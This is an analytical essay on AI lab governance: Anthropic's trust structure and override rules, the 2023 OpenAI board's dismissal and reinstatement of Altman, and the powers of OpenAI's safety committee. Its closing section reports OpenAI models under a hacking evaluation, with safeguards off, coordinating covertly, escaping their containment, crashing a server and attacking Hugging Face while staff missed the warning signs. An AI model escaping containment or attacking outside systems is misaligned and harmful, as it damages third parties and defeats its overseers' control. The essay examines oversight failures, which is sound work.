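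Matheny and Christiano probably knew more about AI policy and safety than the trustees who stayed, and they left for reasons closely connected to that expertise. People who understand AI well enough to supervise a lab tend to have, or be offered, jobs that conflict with supervising one. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The later appointments brought in experience of national security, law and economics. In *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, Stan (2026) called Bernanke a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis, which seems useful preparation for a body that Anthropic designed for extreme events. But he is not an AI expert, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Mowshowitz has a point, although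 trustees mainly choose directors and can ask specialists for advice. A lack of AI expertise matters most if they have to judge whether management's account of a dangerous model is accurate.

### The trustee who went to work for Anthropic

Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, a role in which he helped choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's executives. He left the same year to become an executive himself, as the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and its relationships with governments around the world.

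Trustees can't own a stake in Anthropic because an owner gains when the company does. A trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a similar reason to keep its executives happy, and the ban on owning shares doesn't address that. The job could easily be worth more than a small shareholding. Cuéllar's move may also influence trustees who never discuss a job with Anthropic, since they now know a colleague got one.

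A company looking for someone to deal with governments might well have hired Cuéllar even if he had never been a trustee. He had been a justice of the California Supreme Court, had worked in three presidential administrations, and had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. He gave up his seat to take the job, and the Trust, not Anthropic's management, will choose his replacement. He may also be more willing than most executives to take the Trust's concerns seriously.

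This seems the more likely explanation of his conduct, but the rules that allowed the move are harder to defend. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't say when talks about the job began or whether Cuéllar stayed out of the Trust's business during them. If he helped choose a director or judge management's performance during that time, he had a conflict of interest, however well he behaved.

It would help if trustees had to report any discussion of a job at Anthropic immediately and stop taking part in decisions, then wait a year after leaving the Trust before joining the company. American law has a similar rule for auditors. An accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. A waiting period would put off some good candidates, and the Trust already had trouble filling its seats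 in 2024 and 2025. It still seems worthwhile, because the Trust has little to offer the public if people doubt its independence.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust's design experimental, and in 2023 it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the Trust gained seats. These provisions protected the company against trustees who proved foolish or captured by an outside interest, but they also meant that people with a financial stake could disable the body meant to restrain them.

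According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, until November 2025 the Trust's provisions could be amended by holders of 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T shares and non-voting preferred shares. Founders and preferred shareholders could also amend them by a separate route if enough of each group agreed. An automated check is weak evidence for an exact legal threshold, but the general account is consistent with Anthropic's own description.

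According to loops, by September 2026 the charter no longer contained any way for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. The guide concludes that any power shareholders still had to dissolve the Trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The listing also gave employees other than the co-founders a say through Class E stock, which earns them nothing and carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He adds that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

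Choosing voters who have promised to give their shares away is clever, because they have less to gain from a higher share price, and it is a better safeguard than letting the biggest investors decide. But employees depend on the founders for their jobs and may greatly admire them, and both groups could honestly believe that the Trust was about to ruin the company. The check is strongest if it requires a large majority of each group. If the founders needed only a bare majority of employees' votes, they might win it in a few days.

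The danger from large investors has shrunk. Critics once worried that Amazon and Google, or an activist who bought enough shares, could overrule the trustees and replace the management with people who cared more about profit. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth over $100 billion, but Mowshowitz notes that they receive non-voting shares. (Anthropic also calls these Class N, but they are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock.) Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake is also capped at 12%. Non-voting shares generally gain a vote when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so an activist could gain some votes by buying them, but not enough to outvote the founders.

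The employees' stock expires when the founders' share does, so this way of overruling the Trust should disappear at the same time. The Trust will probably be strongest after most of the founders have gone. That timing is strange if the most dangerous decisions about AI come in the next few years, as Anthropic expects. The founders believe they are more trustworthy than whoever replaces them, and the timing makes more sense if they are right.

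The registration statement also covers the possibility that the Trust loses its Class T share. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but the trustees could no longer replace them if they didn't.

### How much Anthropic disclosed, and when

Critics have complained for years that Anthropic asks people to trust a body whose rules they cannot read. When loops wrote in October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement involving the Trust was public. The voting agreement was especially important because it could have required the Trust to choose directors in a particular way. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say that the Trust had elected him, so loops had to work it out by elimination.

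Anthropic had to disclose much more when it went public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the timeline. Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, amended it five times in private, and published its registration statement on 26 October, which gave investors a little over three weeks to read it before trading began. News of the founders' special share had already leaked in September. The amendment of 2 November mostly filled in missing financial figures.

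The 33 published exhibits revealed that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities as well as his own. This may be harmless, and the founders already have a majority on ordinary matters, but it is relevant to judging how much power he has.

Companies may lawfully keep draft filings confidential while regulators review them, and most large ones do. Anthropic also explained the Trust's basic design in 2023, including shareholders' power to override it, although no law required it to. It would therefore be wrong to accuse Anthropic of concealment. But it did not say how large a majority shareholders would need, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust was powerful or mostly symbolic, which was what critics most wanted to know. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the governance plan in its filing.

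### What the Trust could do in a dispute

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The directors it elects would have to agree to dismiss him. If they refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others who might be more willing. If all four of the Trust's seats were filled, its directors could outvote the other three, assuming the decision needed only a simple majority.

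Each of those steps takes time, which the founders could use to gather employees' votes to overrule the Trust, if the rules let them act quickly enough. Anthropic's employees now have votes, and they could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

Anthropic has presented the Trust's lack of a direct power as an advantage. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how worried investors and customers kept asking Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether what happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, which was a safe answer because the Trust had not yet elected a director. Customers benefit if a small group of outsiders can't suddenly throw the company into chaos, but the same obstacles would slow trustees who had a good reason to act.

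There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or opposing management. This is weak evidence either way. The Trust's designers would have hoped for three years without public conflict, and trustees may have changed executives' minds in private. But the public record would look the same if the trustees had never disagreed with the company about anything important.

Outsiders can learn more from the Trust's choice of directors. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior jobs in business or government, and Hastings and Narasimhan are wealthy or prominent enough not to need the position. They could probably resist pressure from a chief executive. But none of the four made his career in AI safety research, so if Anthropic's technical staff disagreed about the risks of a new model, these directors would have to rely on others to judge who was right.

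## How an unfilled board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive and lost

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Sam Altman was no longer chief executive. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had begun the year with nine directors, but three had left without being replaced, so four votes were a majority of the remaining six.

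Early press accounts of these events relied heavily on unnamed sources. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is now possible to confirm some of those accounts and correct others.

### Nine directors become six

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber used tax filings and archived web pages to work out who sat on the board and when. At the start of 2023, the board looked like this.

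| Director | Joined | Background | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015 | OpenAI's chief executive | Lost his job and seat in November; regained the job |
| Greg Brockman (chair) | 2017 | OpenAI's president | Lost his seat in November |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2017 | OpenAI's chief scientist | Voted to dismiss Altman, then left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Voted to dismiss Altman and stayed |
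| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss Altman, then left |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss Altman, then left |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 | Co-founder of LinkedIn | Left between January and March |
| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020 | Former adviser to OpenAI | Left in March |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 | Former Republican congressman | Left in July |

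Hoffman said in March that he was stepping down to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a competing chatbot. *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave, while Hoffman had been telling people that his role at Inflection was small. If this is right, Altman pushed out a director who might later have protected him.

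Zilis, who has children with Musk, resigned on 23 March. Loeber found no stated reason, though Musk had recently begun to criticise OpenAI heavily. Hurd left on 13 July to run for president. American charities may not take part in election campaigns, so it would have been hard for him to stay. When he dropped out of the race three months later, his seat was still empty.

OpenAI had replaced directors faster in the past. Musk left the board in February 2018, and D'Angelo joined two months later. According to Albergotti, Altman tried to add directors in 2023, but the board could not agree on any. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarises *New York Times* reporting that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats.

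The board's even split helps explain the deadlock. Of the six remaining directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner did not. If the voting rule in the charity's January 2016 bylaws (the version it filed with California in 2017) still applied, electing a director took four votes when all six attended, so neither group could fill a seat without help from the other. A seventh director would also have broken future ties, which gave both groups a reason to be choosy. Because the board elected its own members, nobody outside it could break the deadlock.

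The complaints about Altman began before the vacancies. The *New York Times* report also describes a 2021 attempt by a senior scientist, who later helped start Anthropic, and other researchers to persuade the board to remove Altman. They failed and left the company.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before November 2023. In October 2025 he gave a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial), much of which is public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. OpenAI's lawyer read him a sentence from a *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, saying he was waiting until "board dynamics" allowed Altman's removal. Sutskever confirmed this and said he had been waiting for a majority of directors who were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures in quick succession had produced one. Before that, he said, he wasn't planning a dismissal because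 it didn't seem feasible.

### The complaints that reached the directors

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever told her he had serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Sutskever then spoke to all three outside directors, who asked him for screenshots to support his claims. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo.

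Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a second memo criticising Brockman. He used email that disappears after reading and did not include Altman, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

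Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already taken some of her complaints to Altman. In a September 2022 document, she wrote that constant panic over projects and goals was causing chaos, and asked him to raise his concerns with her directly (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). In 2026, she testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

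OpenAI's lawyer found that Sutskever had checked very little of the memo. Sutskever wrote, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, but he never asked Lightcap. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's views on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through the company's safety board. He didn't speak to the colleague, and when the lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the safety board, he said he didn't know.

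Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to contact the people he named, because he fully believed Murati. The memo suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but he didn't know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

The outside directors also had complaints from their own experience that did not depend on Murati. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and described repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India was one warning sign for the directors. Field adds allegations that Altman had misled the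 board about the company's safety processes and his ownership of its start-up fund.

A dispute over Toner's seat made matters worse. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported asking her to leave. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley herself wanted Toner to leave. Toner's departure would have given the three employees a majority of the remaining five directors, so a false statement about who supported it could have changed who controlled the board. The dispute also meant that Toner was judging a chief executive who had discussed removing her.

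Altman denied under oath trying to deceive anyone. He was sorry for what he called misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. But in 2023, while negotiating his return, he had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). In an April 2026 blog post, he admitted avoiding conflict during the dispute, according to AI Directory.

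Both sides may be describing the same behaviour. Someone who dislikes conflict can tell each person what they want to hear, and may remember it as a misunderstanding while the others remember it as a lie. Altman's intentions matter a great deal to a fair judgement of him, but less to a board that has to supervise a company mainly through what its chief executive says. The board can't supervise the company if that information is unreliable, whatever the reason.

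### Four signatures out of six

On 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner all signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive. The document, a trial exhibit, confirms that the four agreed; Albergotti had written that weekend that this was unclear. Under the January 2016 bylaws, four of the six directors could act in writing without notice, so they didn't need to tell Altman or Brockman beforehand.

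With all nine seats filled, a majority would have been five, and the four would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd to join them. Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. On votes alone, one more supporter would not have saved Altman, because four is also a majority of seven, but two would have. Hoffman might still have made a difference by himself, since he had more experience than the others and could have talked a colleague out of it. If one of the four had refused to sign, the board would have split three to three.

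The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* explains that the directors wanted to move quickly and surprise Altman because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. This was a reasonable fear, and Sutskever's testimony confirms that he shared it. But secrecy seriously hampered the directors, because they could not interview many witnesses, prepare the staff or sound out Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, without risking a leak.

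In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. It also said the decision followed "a deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed. He blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. Sutskever is not a neutral witness, since he helped carry out the dismissal, later turned against it, still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he was criticising a process he had started himself, which makes the criticism more believable.

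### From Friday to Tuesday

The board expected Brockman to give up the chair and keep his job, but he quit the same day. Fortune (2023) reported that over the weekend the company told employees that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its financial, safety or security practices, and described it as a breakdown in communications. This would have calmed anyone who feared a scandal, but it also left employees with little reason to accept the loss of a chief executive many of them admired.

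Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would go against its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying, in effect, that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. He thought this might be true in some extreme case but was definitely not true then. The remark is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, because OpenAI's directors owed their loyalty to its mission rather than to the survival of a business. But it must have sounded appalling to employees, and it was a poor way to win over people whose support the directors needed.

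Sutskever also described a proposal, made that Saturday or Sunday, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and let Anthropic's leaders run both. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and was very unhappy about the idea. He remembered the other directors as far more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know who had approached whom. The talks were very brief, and he believed they ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. Directors who had lost faith in OpenAI's management might well look for leaders they trusted more, but the merger would have handed OpenAI to a competitor, and it is hard to imagine the staff accepting it.

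On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, according to Field. At about 2.30 a.m. she told him that things looked "very bad" because the directors were convinced he could not be chief executive. Altman asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees. She thought it would make no difference, because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

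On Monday, employees sent a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. An early count showed 745 signatures from about 770 employees. Field puts the final number at more than 750, and Good Morning America wrote that nearly all of about 800 employees had signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, although his memo had led to the dismissal. He later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

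Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the threat much easier to carry out. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there, and Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under them. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had not told her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said her concerns were entirely about management and that she wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She could have wanted that without wanting the company to lose its chief executive overnight. Still, most of the people who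 signed the letter below her name did not know that much of the evidence against Altman came from her.

### The terms of Altman's return

The two sides reached an agreement on 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers joined as a director. The directors who had dismissed Altman had insisted on an investigation as a condition of leaving, according to the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

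Formally, this was a compromise. Altman had lost his vote on the board, one of his opponents had kept his, and lawyers were going to examine Altman's conduct. But Altman had also helped decide who would supervise him. On the Sunday, he texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a board D'Angelo was trying to arrange. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Altman said he had come back at the board's invitation, because he cared about the mission and the people.

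Altman has also said that he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought back. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this differs from the account in a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who describe Altman gathering advisers at his house to plan his return. The text messages partly fit both accounts. Altman was closely involved in the negotiations, but he also told Murati that he was still willing to walk away if it would help.

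### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary of their findings on 8 March 2024.

The summary partly supports the former directors. WilmerHale found that they acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement gave their real reasons. They had believed that removing Altman would ease the company's management problems. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

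WilmerHale was much more critical of how the directors carried out the dismissal. It found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not foreseen that the company would become unstable. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That leaves open whether the directors made the right choice, because a board can properly dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he did would have forced it to.

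The summary also says that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. That counts against a popular early theory that the board thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. But the summary separates trust from safety too sharply. Directors who can't believe what they hear about safety reviews have a safety problem even when no product has proved dangerous.

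David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, said a board could not accept a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts. Sutskever's testimony shows that the board's evidence on that episode was weak.

OpenAI published only a few paragraphs about the review. Farrow contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which collapsed after accounting scandals. Those investigations led to published reports of hundreds of pages. It is unclear whether a full written report on OpenAI exists. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, while Altman told the *New Yorker* that new directors had received oral briefings, and somebody involved in the review disputed his account.

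Companies often have good reasons to keep such reports private. Witnesses speak more freely if they don't expect their words to become public, and a published report can help people who want to sue. But Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement of the dispute they were investigating, and they then recommended that the board endorse Altman's return. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation. Outsiders know even less, and a fuller account would have done a lot to reassure them.

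### The board as rebuilt by March 2024

On the day it published the summary, OpenAI (2024) also announced four additions to the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined, and Altman returned after less than four months without a seat. With D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor, the board had seven members.

The new directors had run large organisations and dealt with regulators, and some had sat on the boards of listed companies. Their appointment addressed the complaint that the old board lacked experience, but did less to provide expertise in AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that she was concerned that the departing directors' replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

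The new board also had a different relationship to Altman. Three of the four directors who dismissed him had joined before he became chief executive in 2019. In March 2024, D'Angelo was the only outside director who had. The other five were all co-opted, and none had been on the board under another chief executive, though that doesn't mean they would defer to Altman.

OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict of interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could fix a problem, since the 2023 complaints reached the board through private conversations and a disappearing email. It will help only if serious reports reach outside directors without passing through the executives they are about.

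### Why the directors lost

Altman's defenders say the directors were wrong about him. They point out that nearly everyone who worked for him wanted him back, and that the case against him rested partly on complaints nobody had checked. Their argument deserves some weight, because employees know things about a chief executive that outside directors don't. But Altman could have been popular and still have misled the board. Most of the signatories had also not seen the memo, and they had strong financial reasons to want the crisis over.

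The board's size better explains why the dismissal happened than why it failed. Removing Altman and Brockman left four directors. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority and could have refused to resign. They had also ended the deadlock over vacancies, so they could have elected new directors that weekend if they had found willing candidates. That might have been hard, as at least two technology executives reportedly turned down Altman's job before Shear accepted it.

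The missing directors' experience may have mattered more than their votes. Albergotti argues that a start-up is better off with a director who appears to have a conflict, such as Hoffman, than with an inexperienced one. Loeber worries more about conflicts, including those of the directors who stayed. D'Angelo ran Poe, a chatbot platform that partly competed with OpenAI, though nothing in the published testimony suggests that this influenced his vote. Loeber also expected McCauley and Toner to vote alike because both advised the same AI policy organisation. The board needed both experienced directors and directors without conflicts, and with only three outside directors it had too few of at least one kind.

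Poor preparation did more damage. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that any responsible board would have removed Altman if Hagey's reporting is accurate, but he agrees that the directors prepared and explained themselves badly. The employees complained about the process in their letter. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Murati had told the directors she did not want to serve unless they could make the decision look legitimate.

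The board had also badly misjudged how employees would react. Hagey reported that Sutskever had expected them to cheer. Sutskever corrected this under oath, saying he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

The directors may have explained so little because they wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them. A detailed accusation based on secondhand evidence could also have been unfair to Altman or led to a lawsuit. They could instead have put him on leave while lawyers interviewed the people named in the memo. He would still have had time to organise, but the directors would have asked employees to wait for the facts rather than accept a decision already made.

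Better preparation might not have been enough, because the board's legal power was of little use without the support of the staff and Microsoft. OpenAI had few valuable assets besides its employees, and it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. If the employees had carried out their threat to leave, the directors would have controlled a nearly empty company while Altman built the same technology at Microsoft, with no charity supervising him. Even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that this was worse than taking him back.

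Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed the letter would have left. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and refusing becomes awkward once nearly all colleagues have signed. A board with better evidence and Murati's open support might have divided the staff and held out against their threat to leave. Most plausibly, then, employees and Microsoft had the power to defeat the board, and the directors' mistakes united them in using it. A larger board that acted the same way would have had the same problem.

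### Who would run the company in an emergency

The board's announcement in November 2023 outlined a succession plan. Murati would take over immediately while the directors looked for a permanent chief executive, and they expected "a seamless transition". Murati held the post for two days, as did Shear, who replaced her.

Emergency plans usually cover the death or illness of a chief executive, when everybody wants the deputy to succeed. Dismissal is harder because the deputy may owe the job to the dismissed chief executive and may want that person back. The directors knew that Murati had complained about Altman and seem to have assumed that she would support his removal. An emergency successor needs to agree in advance to defend the decision to the staff, or the board needs someone else ready who will.

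When OpenAI announced its main governance changes in March 2024, it did not mention a succession plan for its chief executive. Its new governance guidelines may still cover succession, and companies normally keep the names in such plans private, so the omission is weak evidence about what the board has prepared. Listing on the New York Stock Exchange could reveal a little more, because the exchange requires companies to publish guidelines that cover management succession, including in an emergency, but not to name the successor.

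## What OpenAI's safety committee can see and stop

A board can supervise only what it knows about, and it learns most of that from the managers it supervises. Managers write the board's briefing papers, suggest its agenda and decide which problems are serious enough to mention. Outside directors usually have other jobs, so they have to rely on managers for much of this. As a result, a board may have all the legal power it needs but not find out in time that it should use it.

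OpenAI's earlier board had this problem with ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a member of that board, learned of its November 2022 release on Twitter. She told the story in a 2024 podcast interview, and Bret Taylor replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. He noted that WilmerHale had not traced Altman's dismissal to worries about product safety. Altman said he remembered events differently. He said the board had discussed OpenAI's release plans and the company had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview.

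Altman's explanation is believable, because similar models had been available to developers for months and hardly anyone predicted how popular a chatbot built on them would be. But if he is right, managers didn't tell the directors about the most important launch in the company's history because they didn't realize it mattered. A board that hears only what managers consider important won't hear about anything whose importance they underestimate.

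In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to pass the warnings on. OpenAI has a committee for its most serious risks, so the main question is whether warnings reach it.

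### What the committee can do

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. OpenAI said at the time that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The 2025 agreements kept the committee and made it part of the charity, outside OpenAI Group.

Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can halt a release or require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, presumably because the committee belongs to a separate legal entity whose decisions might not otherwise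 bind the company.

Only the mission counts in these decisions, so members who held back a profitable model for three months would not have to show that the delay was worth what it cost investors.

As an observer at OpenAI Group, the committee's chair, Kolter, also receives any additional information about safety and security that the company's directors are sent. If managers don't tell the directors about an incident, this provision gives him no right to hear about it either. The Foundation has a separate right to reasonable access to OpenAI Group's research, models and employees. This could let the committee learn much more, but the committee needs to know what to ask for.

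The committee's membership may also limit how independently it can act. In September 2024 the members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and Paul Christiano joined two years later. If nobody has left, three of the five also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and Kolter and Christiano would need one of those three to vote with them to form a majority. Those three must ignore revenue in committee work, then consider it again when they decide most other questions on the Group's board.

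### The documents OpenAI keeps private

Outsiders can't read the documents that set the exact limits of these powers. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the Foundation board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority, and the contract language that establishes the committee's approval right. The agreement on what staff and resources OpenAI Group must provide is also private. At least one regulator can check the limits, because California's attorney general was due a copy of the approval contract and must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

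Outsiders also don't know what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision. Releasing a model that could help with cyberattacks must be one. Signing a contract with the Pentagon might be another, and the campaigners asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract. In 2025 Not For Private Gain also regretted that the duty to consider only the mission does not explicitly cover lobbying. A company could affect public safety at least as much by opposing a law as by releasing a product.

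The memorandum requires the approval right to be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring. OpenAI has not described that practice, which makes the standard less useful. If the committee rarely intervened before October 2025, it could continue to intervene rarely and still comply.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony, quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying a model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

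This record is better than many critics expected, and Kolter gave it under oath. The informal delays are also encouraging. Directors who ask for more data when a briefing doesn't convince them are doing their job, and will often get a safer result that way than through confrontation.

Kolter's quoted testimony does not cover which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Delaying a model for a week to finish a test is a much smaller intervention than refusing to approve it until the company fixes it. It is also unclear whether managers accepted the delays without resistance because they respect the committee or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. Refusing to approve a model that executives badly wanted to release would be a harder test of the committee, but by Kolter's account that had not happened by May 2026.

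### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their usual safeguards switched off, and the models escaped the environment meant to contain them. The weeks before the attack provide the best available evidence of how information moves from OpenAI's staff to its directors.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
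|---|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that should have worked separately began exchanging messages | A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance |
| 26 May | Models reached the open internet | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continued | Staff linked it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff patched it, then resumed the evaluations |
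| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI had still not made the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack | Management knew |
| 24 July | OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review | The committee knew by this date |

Most of these details come from OpenAI's own technical report, published in August. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote its admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

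The committee's role is much less clear. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the spokesperson's statement of 24 July that the committee was overseeing the review. That was more than eight weeks after an OpenAI team saw that models had reached the internet. In September, Not For Private Gain still did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any role in the decisions that followed.

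If the committee did hear about the escapes in May or June, it has to explain why testing continued. It seems more likely that the news never reached the committee because the people who knew did not think it was important enough. The advice of 27 June suggests this, as does an OpenAI employee's remark, quoted by the campaigners, that "related incidents have been happening for a while". When models escape often and nothing terrible follows, staff can easily start to see escapes as routine.

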